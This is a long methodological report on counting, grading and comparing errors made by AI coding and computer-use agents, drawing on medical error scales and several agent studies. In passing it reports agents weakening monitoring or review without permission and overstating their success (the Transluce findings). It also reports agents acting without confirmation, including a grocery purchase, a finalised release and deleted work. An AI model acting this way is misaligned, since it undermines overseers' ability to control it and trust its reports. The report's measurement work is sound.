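Conversions often fail because the error rate comes from one study and the exposure from another. For example, the first release of SWE-chat contained 355,000 tool calls in 6,000 sessions, or about 59 calls per session. Combining this with the 0.8% of calls that Anthropic judged irreversible gives an average of 0.47 irreversible actions per session. If the calls were independent, the share of sessions with at least one would be

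$$1 - (1 - 0.008)^{59} \approx 38\%$$

Only about half of Anthropic's calls came from software engineering, and its example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which an open-source developer's coding agent probably does rarely. We therefore cannot conclude that more than a third of coding sessions contain an irreversible action.

The number of calls per session also changes between releases of the dataset. The September 2026 release by Baumann and colleagues averages about 111, for which the same calculation gives 59%. Between the two releases, the number of repositories grew from 205 to 707 and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69%, so the mix of users and products changed too.

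Even with the right population, the formula would overstate the share, because it treats every session as having the average number of calls. If 90% of sessions had 10 calls and 10% had 500, the mean would still be 59. About 8% of the short sessions and 98% of the long ones would contain an irreversible action, or only 17% of all sessions.

Clustering would lower the share of affected sessions further. If affected sessions averaged five irreversible actions, an overall mean of 0.47 per session would imply that only about 9% of sessions were affected. The mean doesn't depend on how the actions are distributed across sessions, so converting a rate into an average number of events is safer than converting it into a share of sessions.

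### Errors per run and per call on the same tasks

*LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) takes errors and exposure from the same runs. It had coding agents turn 33 designs from Figma, a design program, into working websites. A language model extracted errors from the transcripts of 96 runs. About 71% of these errors were tool failures, such as timeouts and missing files, so most were probably not consequential errors, but the choice of denominator raises the same problem.

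Codex made 273 errors in 34 runs and 3,339 calls. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, made 165 errors in 30 runs and 2,092 calls.

| | Codex | Gemini CLI | Codex compared with Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per run | 98 | 70 | 41% more |
| Errors per run | 8.0 | 5.5 | 46% more |
| Errors per 100 calls | 8.2 | 7.9 | 4% more |
| Unrecovered errors per run | 2.1 | 2.0 | 4% more |
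| Unrecovered errors per 100 calls | 2.1 | 2.9 | 26% fewer |

Codex looks much worse than Gemini CLI per run but about the same per call, because it made more calls in each run. If the errors were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be 20% to 77% more errors for Codex per run, and 15% fewer to 26% more per call, so only the per-run comparison would show a clear difference between the agents.

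The ranking reverses if only unrecovered errors count. Codex recovered from 74% of its errors and Gemini CLI from 64%, which left 71 and 60 unrecovered. Codex has slightly more unrecovered errors per run but about a quarter fewer per call. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The rate per run is the fairer comparison here, because the agents worked from the same designs and their users would want finished websites, however many calls that took.

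The benchmark also includes a "failure rate" of 9.4% for Codex and 8.4% for Gemini CLI. These rates have the same denominator as the 8.2 and 7.9 errors per 100 calls in the table but a different numerator, because Gupta and Chandwani divided failed calls, rather than extracted errors, by total calls. At 9.4%, Codex had about 314 failed calls, compared with 273 extracted errors.

The agents also had different chances of discovering their errors. When Claude Code or Gemini CLI previewed a website, an automatic check looked for crashes, blank pages and broken links, and gave the agent instructions for what to do next. Codex had no equivalent way to run the check and received only the preview tool's raw output. The results table records a preview for only 5 of the 34 Codex runs, but for all 30 Gemini CLI runs. Codex may therefore have made errors that never appeared in its transcripts.

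### Why medians give the wrong answer

Multiplying a per-turn rate by the median number of turns per session can also give the wrong per-session rate. In the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, the median was three turns in an editor and five on the command line. Multiplying these medians by the rates given earlier, 0.132 and 0.051 misalignment episodes per turn, gives 0.40 and 0.26 episodes per session, well below the actual 0.85 and 0.68.

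Readers can work out the number of episodes per session from the published percentages. Violations of a developer's explicit constraints make up 32.26% of episodes in editors, 49.49% on the command line and 38.33% overall. The overall percentage lies about 35% of the way from the editor figure to the command-line figure, so about 35% of the 16,118 episodes must have come from the command line. That is roughly 5,700 episodes in 8,343 sessions, or 0.68 per session. The other 10,400 or so came from 12,231 editor sessions, or 0.85 per session. Tang and colleagues have released labels for every session, so readers can also calculate these rates directly.

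Multiplying a per-turn rate by the median number of turns per session gives the wrong per-session rate, because a few very long sessions contain a large share of all turns. If five sessions have 1, 2, 3, 4 and 30 turns, the median is 3 and the mean is 8. At 0.1 episodes per turn, we would expect four episodes in the 40 turns, or 0.8 per session, but using the median gives 0.3.

Real editor sessions are similarly skewed. *Programming by Chat* (2026), an earlier study from the same group, analysed 74,998 developer messages in 11,579 editor sessions, a mean of 6.5 messages per session. Multiplying by 0.132 gives 0.86, very close to the figure derived from the percentages. On the command line, 0.68 episodes per session implies a mean of about 13 turns, more than twice the median.

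Converting the rates correctly doesn't explain why the two settings differ. Tang and colleagues warn that the groups used different agents for different tasks, and the command-line sessions are concentrated later in the study period. The overall rate fell by 0.000264 episodes per turn per day, or about 0.12 over the 15 months they analysed, which is more than the difference between editors and the command line. Some of this decline may come from the growing share of command-line sessions, so the data can't separate the effect of the setting from that of newer models.

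### Different work, supervision and detection

Two rates can share a denominator and still not be comparable. One common reason is a difference in *case mix*, the blend of tasks, permissions and supervision behind each rate. People choose which agent to use for which job, so two agents may get different tasks. Baumann and colleagues' SWE-chat dataset records only one agent's answer to each prompt, so it doesn't show how another agent would have handled the same request.

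Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) illustrates the problem. Transluce examined 8,600 transcripts from SWE-chat and from its own use of coding agents. It found severe cases of agents weakening monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions, and severe cases of agents overstating their success in 1.8%. It also gives per-session results for individual models, but warns that these are not reliable for comparing models because each model worked on a different, non-random part of the data.

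Supervision also affects the rate, because reviewers stop some errors before they do damage, and the amount of supervision changes over time. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session in Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so it probably did need less help. Taken alone, though, the drop could mean that people were paying less attention.

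Companies also differ in what share of their errors they find. Suppose one company's agents make 20 errors in 1,000 tasks and its staff find 18. Another company's agents make 40 errors in the same number of tasks, but its staff find only 12. The second company would report a third fewer errors even though its agents made twice as many.

The method of detection can hide a difference completely. In SWE-chat's Claude Code sessions, users push back after roughly 46% of prompts, whether the agent wrote virtually all of the committed code, some of it or none. Baumann and colleagues also scanned the code for security flaws with a program called Semgrep. They found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote virtually all of the code, compared with 0.12 when humans wrote all of it. Pushback and vulnerabilities are different events with different denominators, so the results don't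 contradict each other. But a researcher who looked only at pushback would have no reason to suspect the difference in security.

### Adjusting for the mix of tasks

*Standardisation* deals with one of these problems. An analyst divides the tasks into categories, calculates each agent's error rate in every category, then works out what each agent's overall rate would be if both had done the same mix of tasks.

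In this example, two agents make routine edits and deploy code to live websites. The last row uses their combined work, 1,300 edits and 700 deployments, as the common mix.

| | Agent X: errors / tasks | Agent X: rate | Agent Y: errors / tasks | Agent Y: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine edits | 9 / 900 | 1% | 2 / 400 | 0.5% |
| Deployments | 8 / 100 | 8% | 30 / 600 | 5% |
| All tasks | 17 / 1,000 | 1.7% | 32 / 1,000 | 3.2% |
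| Standardised | | 3.5% | | 2.1% |

Y's overall rate is nearly twice X's, although Y has the lower rate in both categories. This is Simpson's paradox, and it occurs here because Y's users gave it six times as many deployments, which are riskier than the other category for both agents. Standardising both rates to the same mix of categories gives Y the lower overall rate.

The adjusted rates are less certain than they look because they depend on small numbers. X's 8 errors in 100 deployments are compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%, and standardisation gives those deployments more weight than they had in X's original rate. Finer categories would group more similar tasks together but leave even fewer errors in each category.

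The choice of common mix can also change which agent has the lower overall error rate. If Y got 10% of its deployments wrong instead of 5%, its overall rate would be lower than the other agent's for a customer with less than 20% deployments in its mix, and higher for a customer with more than 20%. A customer should therefore compare agents using the mix of tasks it expects to have.

In the SWE-chat data, the overall vulnerability rate depends heavily on how the types of code are weighted. There were 0.12 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in code written entirely by humans, 0.15 in code written jointly and 0.47 in code written almost entirely by agents. Baumann and colleagues give an overall rate of 0.13, which implies that agent-written commits contributed only a small share of the lines. But those commits came from 41% of the sessions, while 34% of sessions produced joint code and 25% human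 code. Weighting the same three rates by session share would give an average of 0.27, about twice as high.

Standardisation corrects only for recorded differences. If users trust Y more, they may give it the hardest deployments, and the single label "deployment" would hide this. They may also supervise Y less because it has worked well for them. Adjusting for supervision then helps a buyer who will supervise both agents equally, but not one who wants to know what happens when people use each agent as they usually do.

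A more reliable approach is to give both agents the same tasks, or to assign incoming tasks to them at random, as Meta did when it tested automatic corrections on half of its live traffic. Random assignment also balances the unrecorded differences, apart from chance variation, but it doesn't correct for people detecting one agent's errors more easily than the other's.

### The case against comparing institutions

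Medical safety organizations have debated whether such comparisons are worth making. The US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention opposed them in its *Statement on Medication Error Rates*, published in June 2002 according to the blog post *more thoughts on having less* (2012). The statement calls using error rates to compare healthcare organizations, or to track changes over time, "of no value". The council's reasons include differences in patients, workplace culture and the systems for reporting and detecting errors.

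Many hospitals learn about medication errors mainly from voluntary staff reports. A hospital that encourages reporting may therefore record a higher error rate and still be safer, as the blog post points out. *ISMP (US) Contact Us Feedback*, from the medication safety institute ISMP Canada, cites research presented in 2000 that found incident reports to be the least reliable guide to the true error rate.

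Comparing error rates can also discourage reporting, since the easiest way to lower a reported rate is to report fewer errors. Even so, according to ECRI's *why benchmarking error rates is never a good measure of performance*, some healthcare organizations say that some payers and regulators still compare them.

These objections apply strongly to any error rate based on complaints from an agent's users. A company that adds a prominent "report a problem" button will probably record more errors even if its agent hasn't changed. If a regulator ranked companies by complaint rates, they would have a reason to make the button harder to find.

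The objections are weaker when the evidence doesn't depend on voluntary reports. By its title, the council's statement covers only voluntarily reported errors. The council says a consistent rate would require a clearly defined numerator and denominator and standardised data collection, which it considers impracticable for hospitals. People who test agents can come much closer, because they can log every tool call, apply one counting rule and rerun the same task with a different agent, whereas a hospital can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point.

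Logs from agents in everyday use are usually more complete than a hospital's incident reports, but somebody still has to recognise the errors in them. A company can estimate how many errors it misses by having raters check a random sample of sessions in full. Suppose the raters find 50 errors, 20 of which users had reported. If users report the same share elsewhere, 40 reports in a month would mean about 100 errors. With a sample this small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 75 to 145, even if the raters missed nothing.

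If two companies' ranges overlap that much, nobody can tell which agent is safer. A regulator comparing them would learn more by having one team of raters check a random sample of each company's sessions, and standardising for the mix of tasks, than by collecting the companies' own counts.

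## Grading how severe an error is

Even if a regulator's raters found every error in their samples, the totals could mislead readers about which agent does more damage, because a reformatted slide and a destroyed customer database each count as one error. The raters also need to grade *severity*, which can mean either how much harm an error did or how much it could have done. They have to decide which to grade, because an error caught in time may do almost no harm when it could have done a great deal.

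### Actual, averted and potential harm

One of Operator's more serious mistakes in OpenAI's test was a medication reminder set for the wrong date. Suppose a real user asks for a reminder to take a tablet on Tuesday, and the agent sets it for Wednesday. She notices on Monday evening and corrects the date. A rater could grade three different things:

- *Actual harm* is what somebody really had to bear or repair. She spent a minute changing the date.
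- *Averted harm* is what would have followed if nobody had intervened. She would have taken the tablet a day late, which hardly matters for a vitamin but could bring on a seizure if she has epilepsy.
- *Worst credible harm* is the worst that a mistake of this kind could plausibly do to any user. Some people who ask for reminders depend on their medicine to stay alive, so the worst credible harm is death, even if this user takes vitamins.

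The reminder is therefore trivial if graded by actual harm and potentially fatal if graded by worst credible harm. If she hadn't noticed the mistake, the actual harm would have been greater, but the worst credible harm would have been the same. Actual harm depends partly on luck and on how closely people check the agent's work. Raters can avoid that dependence by grading worst credible harm, but then they have to imagine what might have happened.

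Researchers often use "potential harm" for both averted harm and worst credible harm, but raters need different information to judge each. A rater has to know which medicine this user takes to judge averted harm, but only what people generally use reminders for to judge worst credible harm.

The difference between actual and potential harm is large in medical data. In *Assessing the severity of medication administration errors identified in an observational study*, Assunção-Costa, Pinto and colleagues (2023) had a physician, a nurse and two pharmacists grade 203 errors from a Brazilian hospital by potential harm, from 0 (none) to 10 (death). In one case, staff offered a patient a tablet of warfarin, a blood thinner, meant for somebody else. An observer stepped in before the patient took it, so there was no actual harm, but the panel's average score was above 7, which put the error in the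 "severe" group.

*Incidence and Severity of Prescribing Errors in Parenteral Nutrition for Pediatric Inpatients* took a similar approach to errors in prescriptions for intravenous feeding. Three senior specialists graded each error as if it had reached the child. They knew the child's age, weight and recent laboratory results, but not what happened afterwards.

OpenAI described Operator's five worst errors as irreversible to some degree "or possibly severe", a label that combines reversibility with potential harm. It covers both the wrong food order, which is hard to undo but does little harm, and the medication reminder, which is easy to correct but could do a lot of harm. Anthropic's risk scores for tool calls, from 1 to 10, also rate potential rather than actual harm.

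### Four scales and what they measure

Tang and colleagues wrote a severity scale for coding agents. A language model labeled each of the 16,118 episodes with the highest level that applied.

| Label | Definition | Share of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing changed, and the developer didn't act on misleading output | 0.08% |
| Effort or trust cost only | The developer spent real attention on misleading output, but it wasn't applied to the project | 90.50% |
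| Damage, easily reversed | The agent's change was applied, but a quick revert undoes it | 8.44% |
| Damage, hard to reverse | Somebody has to rebuild a substantial part, or the loss is effectively permanent | 0.07% |
| Unobservable | The conversation doesn't show the outcome | 0.91% |

The two damage levels differ only in how hard the damage is to undo. An afternoon-long outage of a shop's website and a slide in the wrong format are both "easily reversed", although the outage could cost far more.

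Hospitals have used a more detailed scale for many years. It comes from NCC MERP (2022), the US council that opposed comparing hospitals by their error rates. It has nine categories:

| Category | Definition |
|---|---|
| A | Circumstances could have caused an error |
| B | An error occurred but didn't reach the patient |
| C | The error reached the patient but did no harm |
| D | The patient needed monitoring to confirm there was no harm, or treatment to prevent it |
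| E | Temporary harm that needed treatment |
| F | Temporary harm that led to a hospital stay or prolonged one |
| G | Permanent harm |
| H | The patient needed treatment to stay alive |
| I | Death |

NCC MERP describes category A as "no error", B to D as "error, no harm", E to H as "error, harm" and I as "error, death". An error can be placed in E or above, except in H, if it may have contributed to the harm. The index grades actual outcomes, so the intercepted warfarin tablet would be in B, the second lowest of the nine categories. The order of the higher categories is debatable, because a patient who needs resuscitation and recovers fully is in H, above a patient with a permanent disability in G.

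The US military's safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, grades what a hazard could result in, which is closer to worst credible harm. Engineers use it to assess equipment before an accident happens. An outcome needs to meet only one of the criteria in a row:

| Category | Harm to people | Harm to the environment | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant and irreversible | $10 million or more |
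| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries that may put at least three people in hospital | Significant but reversible | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | An injury that costs at least one working day | Moderate and reversible | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | An injury that costs no working days | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

This edition of the standard raised the dollar amounts, so the same loss can fall into a lower category than in the previous edition. Anyone who compares severity grades over several years has to check that the thresholds haven't changed.

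The EU's AI Act has a single threshold instead of a scale. Article 3(49), as adopted in 2024, defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
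- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition covers only actual harm, so a near miss doesn't qualify, however much harm it could have caused. The wrongly dated reminder is not a serious incident if the user corrects it, but it could be one if she misses the dose and becomes seriously ill.

### Where coding errors fall

The next table applies all four to the same errors. The first four rows use cases and labels from Tang and colleagues, and the last is hypothetical.

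| Error | Tang and colleagues | NCC MERP | *MIL-STD-882E* | Serious incident in the EU? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent wrongly blames a failed build on outdated settings | Effort or trust cost only | C | Negligible | No |
| An agent changes the format of a presentation when asked to explain it | Easily reversed | C | Negligible | No |
| An agent adds a software test that expects the wrong answer | Easily reversed | C | Negligible | No |
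| An agent's change to a login service destroys user data | Hard to reverse | C | Depends on the possible loss | Possibly |
| An agent corrupts a hospital's dosage records and a patient dies | Hard to reverse | I | Catastrophic | Yes |

Each scale distinguishes well only within the range of harm it was written for. The medical index defines harm as pain or impairment of a person's body or mind, so it puts the first four errors all in category C. The military standard treats any purely financial loss under $100,000 as negligible, although a loss of $50,000 could close a small business. Tang and colleagues' scale separates the everyday errors better, but gives the same label to the loss of some user accounts and a patient's death.

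Most coding-agent errors fall far below the legal threshold for a serious incident. In 98.9% of the episodes, the harm was wasted effort or easily reversed damage, and only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In these, for example, one agent finalised a release without confirmation, another deleted uncommitted work, and a third downgraded essential packages in a system for training models. Such errors can set a developer back by days, but they rarely kill anyone or shut down a power grid. The count of serious incidents would therefore be zero for almost every coding agent, so it couldn't show which of two agents does more damage.

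An ordinary office agent is most likely to cross the threshold by breaching fundamental rights. That part of the definition doesn't include the words "serious" or "irreversible", and EU data protection law exists partly to protect such rights. An agent that emails a patient's medical record to a stranger could arguably meet the definition with one tool call. The definition also doesn't make clear whether lost data count as property.

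An incident that meets the definition doesn't always have to be reported. The Act's main reporting rule, in Article 73, applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, and most coding agents are not high-risk. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty to track and report serious incidents.

### How often raters agree

Two researchers independently labelled 100 of the episodes that Tang and colleagues had collected. They chose the same severity label for 71% of the episodes and the same cause for 65%. They then discussed their disagreements and settled on one label for each episode. The model judge matched the agreed severity label in 64% of cases (95% confidence interval 54% to 73%), its lowest accuracy on the six things it labelled. It was right 96% of the time about whether the conversation showed a resolution.

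These results cast some doubt on the figure of 90.50%. If the judge labelled 90 of the 100 episodes "effort or trust cost only", as its overall share suggests, it gave the other 10 a different label. The judge and the researchers agreed on 64 episodes. The researchers could therefore have chosen "effort or trust cost only" for at most 74 episodes, which would include all 64 agreements and all 10 episodes to which the judge gave another label. Even at the upper end of the confidence interval for agreement, the researchers' share would be at most 83%.

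Tang and colleagues don't say which labels the researchers chose instead. Only nine of the 100 episodes were eligible for a check of where damage had occurred, so the researchers may mostly have chosen "none" or "unobservable" rather than finding much more damage. The outcome was probably unobservable in more than 0.91% of episodes, because the conversations rarely show how an episode was resolved. A developer may discover days later that an apparently harmless change broke something.

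A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with the first on 68% of severity labels, about as often as the two researchers agreed with each other. The models differed mainly on whether an episode involved effort alone or easily reversed damage. The first model repeated its own label 83% of the time when Tang and colleagues asked it about severity in a separate prompt instead of together with the other questions.

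The estimated share of episodes at the rarest level, hard to reverse, is the least certain. The second model read the logs itself and rated fewer than 2% of 362 episodes as hard to reverse. That result is consistent with the original 0.07%, but also with a share more than 20 times as high. At 0.07%, a sample of this size would contain about 0.25 such episodes on average.

### Agreement on the medical scales

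Medical researchers usually report agreement as *kappa*, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

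Kappa can't be compared directly with percentage agreement because it corrects for agreement by chance. Two raters who spread their answers widely might agree on 20% of cases by chance. If they actually agree on 69%, kappa is 0.61. If two other raters each put 80% of cases at one level, 10% at another and 5% at each of two more, they would agree on about 66% by chance. Agreement on 71% would then give a kappa of only about 0.16. Tang and colleagues report percentages because kappa can be low when one label dominates, even if the raters agree on most cases.

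Published figures for agreement between raters using the medical index vary widely. *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007) asked users of an error-reporting system to grade 27 written scenarios, and the 101 participants reached a kappa of 0.61. Some participants also had a paper or computerised decision aid to guide them to a category, but they agreed with each other no better than those who had only the index.

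Real cases seem to be harder to grade consistently. In *Reliability of the assessment of preventable adverse drug events* (2008), five pharmacists and five physicians graded 30 possible medication errors in hospital patients. Kappa for all ten raters was 0.25. Each profession then discussed the cases and agreed on a joint set of grades, but kappa between the two sets was still only 0.30. Discussion can settle differences within a group without bringing its grades closer to those of another group that looks at the cases differently.

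Using fewer levels usually improves agreement. In the written scenarios, kappa rose from 0.61 to 0.74 when the researchers reduced the nine categories to six. In the hospital cases, it rose from 0.25 to 0.36 when the only question was whether harm had occurred. Kunac, Reith and colleagues (2006), in *Inter- and intra-rater reliability for classification of medication related events*, found the same pattern in hospitalised children, using a different scale. Kappa was between 0.06 and 0.34 for seven levels of seriousness, but 0.50 for two levels, "serious" and "not serious".

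The improvement came with a loss of detail. The researchers reduced nine categories to six by combining C with D, and E with F and H. Raters no longer had to distinguish an error that caused temporary harm needing simple treatment from one after which the patient needed resuscitation. That may be the most important distinction on the scale for a hospital.

Training can produce much better agreement. The pharmacists in *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system* practised on the same patient records and discussed their differences before they began work. Their kappa for severity was at least 0.76 at the start and 1.0 a year later. *Drug-related problems and their predictors in pediatric community-acquired infections* reports a kappa of 0.82 for the tenth of the cases that a second pharmacist regraded. But close colleagues can learn to make the same mistakes,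 so high agreement doesn't prove that the grades are right.

### Why severity is hard to grade

A conversation log often lacks the facts that determine how much harm an error caused. If an agent deletes a folder, the log may not show whether there was a backup, whether anyone needed the files, or how long it took to replace them. Missing context may also explain why raters agreed less about real hospital patients than about written scenarios, where they all had the same short description.

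Harm also depends on the victim. Losing a folder of test data may set one developer back two days and not affect another at all. Raters can grade the harm to the actual victim or to a typical one, but they will disagree if they haven't settled which.

Hindsight affects severity grades just as it affects judgements about which calls are risky. Grading the worst credible harm first, with the outcome hidden, and actual harm afterwards helps limit this effect. The specialists who graded the feeding prescriptions didn't know the children's outcomes.

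Finally, the records are long. In *AgentLens*, which presents a test for coding agents, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) describe applying a multi-page set of criteria to a long agent log as exhausting and error-prone for people. They had the impression that a model judge agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other, but had run only small, informal experiments.

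The published definitions also leave some room for disagreement. In the pagination case described earlier, Tang and colleagues' model labelled the unwanted scrolling page as an effort cost, but it labelled another agent's change to a presentation's format as easily reversed damage. Both agents applied an unwanted change to the project, so both changes should count as damage under the written definition. A rater who asks whether the change was applied will label the scrolling page differently from one who asks whether anything was damaged.

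Three precautions deal with much of this. Raters should have *anchored examples*, which are real cases on both sides of each boundary between grades, each with an agreed grade and the reason for it. They should grade actual harm, worst credible harm and ease of undoing separately, because a single label doesn't show which of them determined the grade. They should also have an "unobservable" level and be told to use it whenever the record lacks the necessary evidence. Otherwise they will tend to assume that damage they can't see didn't happen.

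Averaging several raters' scores is a poor substitute for publishing each one, because an average can hide disagreement. In Assunção-Costa and colleagues' study, the four judges' average scores ranged from 2.6 to 7.7 on the 11-point scale, and 83% of the errors fell in the "moderate" group. If two judges gave an error a 2 and two gave it a 9, its average would be 5.5, as if everyone had considered it moderate. The individual grades would show that half the panel thought it trivial and half thought it nearly fatal.

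### Five errors on one scale

The example scale below is for agents that work with code, files and online services. It grades actual harm, and its cutoffs in hours and days are a matter of judgement.

| Level | What somebody had to bear or repair | Anchored example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing outside the conversation | A mistyped command fails and changes nothing |
| 1 | Up to an hour of work, or a loss the victim would soon forget | An agent renames some files and the user renames them back |
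| 2 | Up to a week of work, a loss the victim has to budget for, or a short disruption for outsiders | An online shop can't take orders for an afternoon |
| 3 | More than a week of work, a loss that forces the victim to change plans, or a leak of sensitive information | A company loses its customer records and has no backup |
| 4 | Death, serious injury or the end of a business | A wrong dose leaves a patient in intensive care |
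| U | The record doesn't show | An agent deletes a folder and the log ends |

The next table includes four errors discussed earlier and one from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. In that incident, from February 2025, a user asked OpenAI's Operator to compare grocery prices, and it reportedly placed a $31.43 order without asking for confirmation. OpenAI acknowledged the failure.

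Here is how two careful raters might grade them:

| Error | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Why they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent changes a presentation's format | 1 | 1 | They agree |
| Operator buys $31.43 of groceries | 1 | 2 | Rater 2 adds something for the failed safeguard |
| An agent pushes unreviewed code to a live website | 1 | 2 | Rater 1 counts the colleague's repair time, and rater 2 assumes that customers had trouble |
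| A change to a login service destroys user data | 2 | 3 | They make different guesses about how many users lost their accounts |
| A user corrects a wrongly dated medication reminder | 1 | 3 | Rater 2 grades the dose she might have missed |

They agree on only one of the five errors, but a clear instruction would settle two of the other four. The scale grades actual harm, so the failed safeguard and the missed dose don't count, and both errors are level 1.

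To settle the other two, the raters need facts that aren't in the scale. For the push, they need to know whether the website worked properly while the unreviewed code was live. For the login service, they need the number of accounts and the time it took to restore them. If nobody can supply these facts, the raters should mark both errors U and publish the plausible range beside each, 1 to 2 for the push and 2 to 3 for the login service. Averaging the grades to 1.5 and 2.5 would suggest that the raters knew more than they did.

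Grading the same errors by worst credible harm changes their order. The presentation error would stay at 1. The grocery purchase might rise to 2 or 3, since an agent that can spend $31.43 without permission may be able to spend much more. The push and the login change would both be at 3 or above, because either could expose or destroy many customers' data. The medication reminder error, which took one minute of its user's time, would rise from 1 to 4, the highest grade.

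## Grading whether an error can be undone

An error like the wrongly dated medication reminder can be dangerous and still easy to correct, so raters need to grade *reversibility* separately from severity. Reversibility covers whether somebody can undo the error's effects, who can do it, how fast, and at what cost.

OpenAI gives a typo in a sent email as an example of a very minor mistake, but nobody can take the typo back once the recipient has read it. A grave error can still be recoverable. Suppose an agent deletes an online shop's production database, which holds its customer and order records. The shop can't sell anything for three hours, but its engineers restore every record from a backup.

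Restoring a database doesn't recover three hours of lost sales. The severity grade counts those losses and the engineers' repair work, so it overlaps with the reversibility grade. A separate reversibility grade is still useful because it points to different safeguards. Backups and regular checks limit the damage from reversible errors, but the only safeguard against permanent ones is to stop the action beforehand. When OpenAI decided which of Operator's actions needed safeguards, it considered both the potential harm and how easy it would be to reverse.

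### Five questions for a rater

Two raters may disagree about whether an error is "reversible" simply because they understand the word differently. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Somebody must have recorded that state in full, whoever is relying on the undo must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Adding time, cost and deadlines gives five questions:

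1. Can anyone restore the earlier state? The emails whose labels Operator removed survived, but unless the mail program had recorded which labels each one carried, the user would have to work that out again.
2. Who can restore it? The agent or the user may be able to, or they may need an administrator or another company.
3. How long does it take, and what does it cost? The cost includes any loss that remains afterwards, such as a cancellation fee.
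4. When does the chance expire? A deleted file may stay in a recycle bin for 30 days, while the medication reminder is only worth correcting before the dose is due.
5. Has anybody else already acted on the result? A colleague may have built on the wrong version of a file, or a stranger may have read a private one.

Whether an error can be undone may depend on details that a log rarely shows. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved drafts and then reopened them. In Chromium and Firefox, a draft in a plain text box came back complete. In Safari, the box was empty. Drafts in an editor with formatting disappeared in all three browsers. The tests used different setups, so the browsers may not explain the whole difference. A rater who saw only "closed the tab" couldn't have graded any of these errors.

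### Four cases

Most developers record versions of their code with Git, which saves changes as commits. Suppose an agent overwrites a shared branch with an older version, and a colleague's commits vanish from the server. She restores them in ten minutes from the copy on her own computer. If the agent also deleted changes that nobody had committed, Git has no record of them. One of the hard-to-reverse episodes that Tang and colleagues found combined both errors.

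Another agent orders the wrong shoes for $80. The user spends 20 minutes returning them and pays $8 for postage, and the shop refunds the $80. Waghmare and Sufi would call this compensation rather than restoration, because the user ends up close to, but not exactly, where she started.

A third agent puts an access key, a string that works like a password, in a public file. An hour later, the owner replaces the key, so the old one stops working. But if somebody used the old key during that hour to copy customer records, replacing it doesn't get the copies back.

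An agent might publish a faulty package, a bundle of code that other developers install in their own programs, and the publisher might withdraw it after 20 minutes. If nobody has installed it by then, almost nothing remains to repair, although some package registries never let anyone reuse the version number. Withdrawing the package doesn't repair the computers of 500 people who have already installed it.

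| Case | Can anyone restore the earlier state? | Who? | Time and cost | When does the chance expire? | Have others acted on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwritten Git history | Yes, except uncommitted work | The colleague | 10 minutes | When the last copy disappears | Anyone who built on the wrong version |
| Refunded purchase | Nearly | The user and the shop | 20 minutes and $8 | At the end of the return period | No |
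| Leaked key, later replaced | Control of access, but not the secrecy of copied records | The key's owner | A few minutes for the key | When somebody first uses the key | The access log may show it |
| Published package | Only if nobody installed it | The publisher and everyone who installed it | Minutes for the publisher, unknown for the others | At the first installation | Up to 500 people |

One error can have several effects, as the example of the key shows. The rater should grade each effect and give the error the grade of the least reversible one. Waghmare and Sufi use the same rule.

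### Minutes, effort and budgets

Published definitions of "easily reversed" differ in whether they measure time or effort. OpenAI counted Operator's errors as easily reversed if they could be undone within a few minutes. Tang and colleagues asked whether a quick revert was enough.

Suppose an engineer can restore a database with one command, but the command takes six hours to run. OpenAI's definition would not count this damage as easily reversed, but Tang and colleagues' arguably would, because the engineer does very little work. Tang and colleagues also use the same hard-to-reverse label for damage that takes a week of rebuilding to fix and damage that no amount of work can repair.

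*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026), a paper on automated planning, defines an action as reversible within a budget *k* if further actions can undo its outcomes at a cost of at most *k*. The boundary between reversible and irreversible therefore depends on the choice of *k*. OpenAI's definition is a special case in which *k* is a few minutes.

A publisher could report how many errors users can undo within several limits. For example, it might report that users could undo 30 of 50 errors within ten minutes and 42 within a day, that 46 were reversible with enough time and resources, and that the other four were permanent. A reader who can tolerate a day's delay would use the figure of 42, and one who can't would use 30.

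### Whether the earlier state is still reachable

Researchers who train agents by trial and error have defined reversibility mathematically. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted to discourage agents from doing unnecessary damage while they work. They measured how easily an agent can get from its current state *x* to another state *y*:

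$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_{\pi}(x;y)}\right]$$

Here π is a rule for choosing actions, *N* is the number of steps that rule takes to reach *y*, and γ is a number above 0 and at most 1. If γ is 1, *R* is the agent's best chance of ever getting back, and an action is irreversible if *R* for the earlier state falls to 0. If γ is 0.9, longer routes count for less, so an undo that is certain to work in three steps gives an *R* of 0.73, and one that takes 20 steps gives 0.12.

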